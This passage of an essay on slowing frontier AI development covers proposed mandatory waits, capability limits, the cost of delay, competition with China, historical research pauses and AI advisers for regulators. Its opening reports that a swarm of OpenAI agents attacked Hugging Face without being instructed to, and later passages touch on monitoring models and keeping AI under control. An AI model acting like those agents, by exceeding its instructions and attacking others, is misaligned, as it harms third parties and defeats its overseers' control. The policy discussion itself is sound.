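He would let companies keep training models but require them to take enough time to make each one safe. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

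This is mainly a case for pausing for safety. A safety pause can end when tests show that a model behaves well, even if nobody can explain its discoveries. Waiting until people understand those discoveries could take much longer. Amodei wants time for researchers to study what happens inside AI models and for the public to debate how to use them, but neither he nor the letter's signers propose delaying a theorem or a drug until people can explain it.

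In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law for leading AI companies. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but the law would make a company that trained a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait, and regulators could block training or deployment past certain levels of ability until safety had improved to match, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

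A fixed wait would matter most if AI research became very fast. If each generation of AI is twice as good as the last and takes three months to produce, a 90-day wait cuts the yearly improvement from 16-fold to fourfold. If a generation takes only one month, the same wait cuts it from about 4,000-fold to eightfold. The real reduction would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. The rule covers only AI research, so a new model could start looking for medicines on its first day.

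But a fixed wait doesn't ensure that people use the time to learn anything. Krenn and his collaborators studied AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors for half a year and still couldn't see why the designs worked, so 90 days may be too short to understand a much more capable model.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. They argue that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. This proposal comes closest to holding progress to human understanding. They suggest setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it doesn't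 show how much people understand. At the first limit, a company could continue only if people could still monitor its models.

Others object to leaving the choice to the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Congressman Greg Casar thinks slowing down is too weak a response. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

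### The cost of waiting

People can die because a discovery is delayed. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If faster discovery would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would lead to about 500,000 more deaths.

A small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe could still justify the delay. There are about eight billion people, so a month's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than about one in 16,000. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so the argument depends on whether companies would use the month to make AI safer. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that restraint could do more harm than good even while a significant risk remained.

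This calculation can't justify delaying an ordinary medicine until someone understands how it works. A new diabetes drug might harm some users, but it won't kill everyone, and a trial followed by careful monitoring can limit the harm. The case for waiting is much stronger for technologies whose failures would be irreversible, such as an engineered organism that spreads by itself.

Critics also worry about losing to rivals. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, says that drug and aviation regulators take years to approve new products, and that China would win if AI models had to wait for approval in the same way (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). President Trump gave a similar answer the day after Amodei's September essay, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI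 development*, 2026). On 19 November, he told leaders at a summit in China that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

In practice the US government has been less consistent. Fortune reports that earlier in 2026 export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and that officials' concerns about GPT-5.6 led OpenAI to delay its full release. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these steps limits how fast AI can advance, but a government that refuses to slow AI in general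 can still delay or suspend a particular model.

### Would competition wear the limit away?

AI companies might all prefer to go slower, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some have slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Google, meanwhile, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

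The size of a company's lead roughly indicates how long it can wait before rivals catch up. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies didn't wait and otherwise progressed at the same speed, two to four 90-day waits would use up that lead. Amodei hopes to preserve it by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of American models. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Agreement on a shared limit therefore looks difficult, although the American and Chinese governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

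Rival countries have sometimes kept to a limit for decades. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and many countries then banned cloning to produce a human baby. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys twenty years later, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person. The bans were easy to keep because human cloning offered little money and no military advantage, and most people found the idea repugnant.

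Biologists chose a much shorter pause for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments because the altered microbes might be dangerous. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which the US government relaxed as evidence of safety accumulated. The pause delayed the field by months, and by 1982 Americans could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. The pause held despite competition, partly because it was short and the researchers knew what they wanted to find out.

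A limit on a technology can hold in some countries but not others, as it did with nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators demanded expensive changes to reactors. Companies ordered almost no new ones for decades, although high interest rates and slow growth in demand for electricity also discouraged them. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, which it could accept because it had other sources of electricity, while China kept building new ones. But governments developed nuclear weapons quickly because of rivalry, and several countries built them after seeing what the first bombs could do.

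Automated AI research looks more like the weapons than cloning, because it promises both profit and power over rivals. Companies can also hide research more easily than products. Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Limits on deployment would therefore probably last longer than limits on discovery.

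Medicine is the best example of a lasting limit on deployment. In the 1980s people with AIDS protested that the FDA was too slow, and drug companies complained that new drugs reached Europeans first. From 1992 the FDA used fees from these companies to hire more reviewers, and the typical review fell from more than two years to about one. Pressure shortened the wait, but companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. Much faster discovery would increase this pressure, since patients would know that many more treatments were awaiting approval.

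### Could AI help people decide faster?

If AI helped people understand the choices, they could shorten these waits without giving up their right to judge. An AI adviser could summarise a drug application, answer a committee's questions immediately and present the best case for each side. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building such tools early and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI. Asimov Press would also rather build tools that explain AI's findings than slow discovery down.

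In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA experiments at local universities for about half a year. A board of residents, most of them without scientific training, questioned experts for months and recommended allowing the work with extra precautions. An AI adviser might have prepared them in days, but they would still have needed time to discuss how much risk their neighbours should bear, and the neighbours would have needed time to object. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that even with superintelligent advice, the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would limit how fast decisions are made.

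If advisers also made people better at understanding AI, OpenAI's proposed limits could rise and still serve their purpose. But a person who seems to follow an explanation may only be trusting it. For example, someone who reads a two-page summary of a 100,000-page application has to trust that the AI included what matters.

Regulators could reduce this reliance by using advisers from competing companies and investigating where they disagree. They could also check a sample of claims against the original data and record how often each adviser's forecasts came true. Outside evaluators could examine the advisers too. But according to thezvi, these evaluators have so far had less access to AI companies than employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets.

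Such checks would work well for medicines, because regulators make many similar decisions and eventually learn which drugs caused harm. They would help much less with a decision nobody had made before, such as whether to let an AI design its successor without human involvement. People would have no past cases for judging how far to trust the advice, and they might not be able to reverse a mistake.
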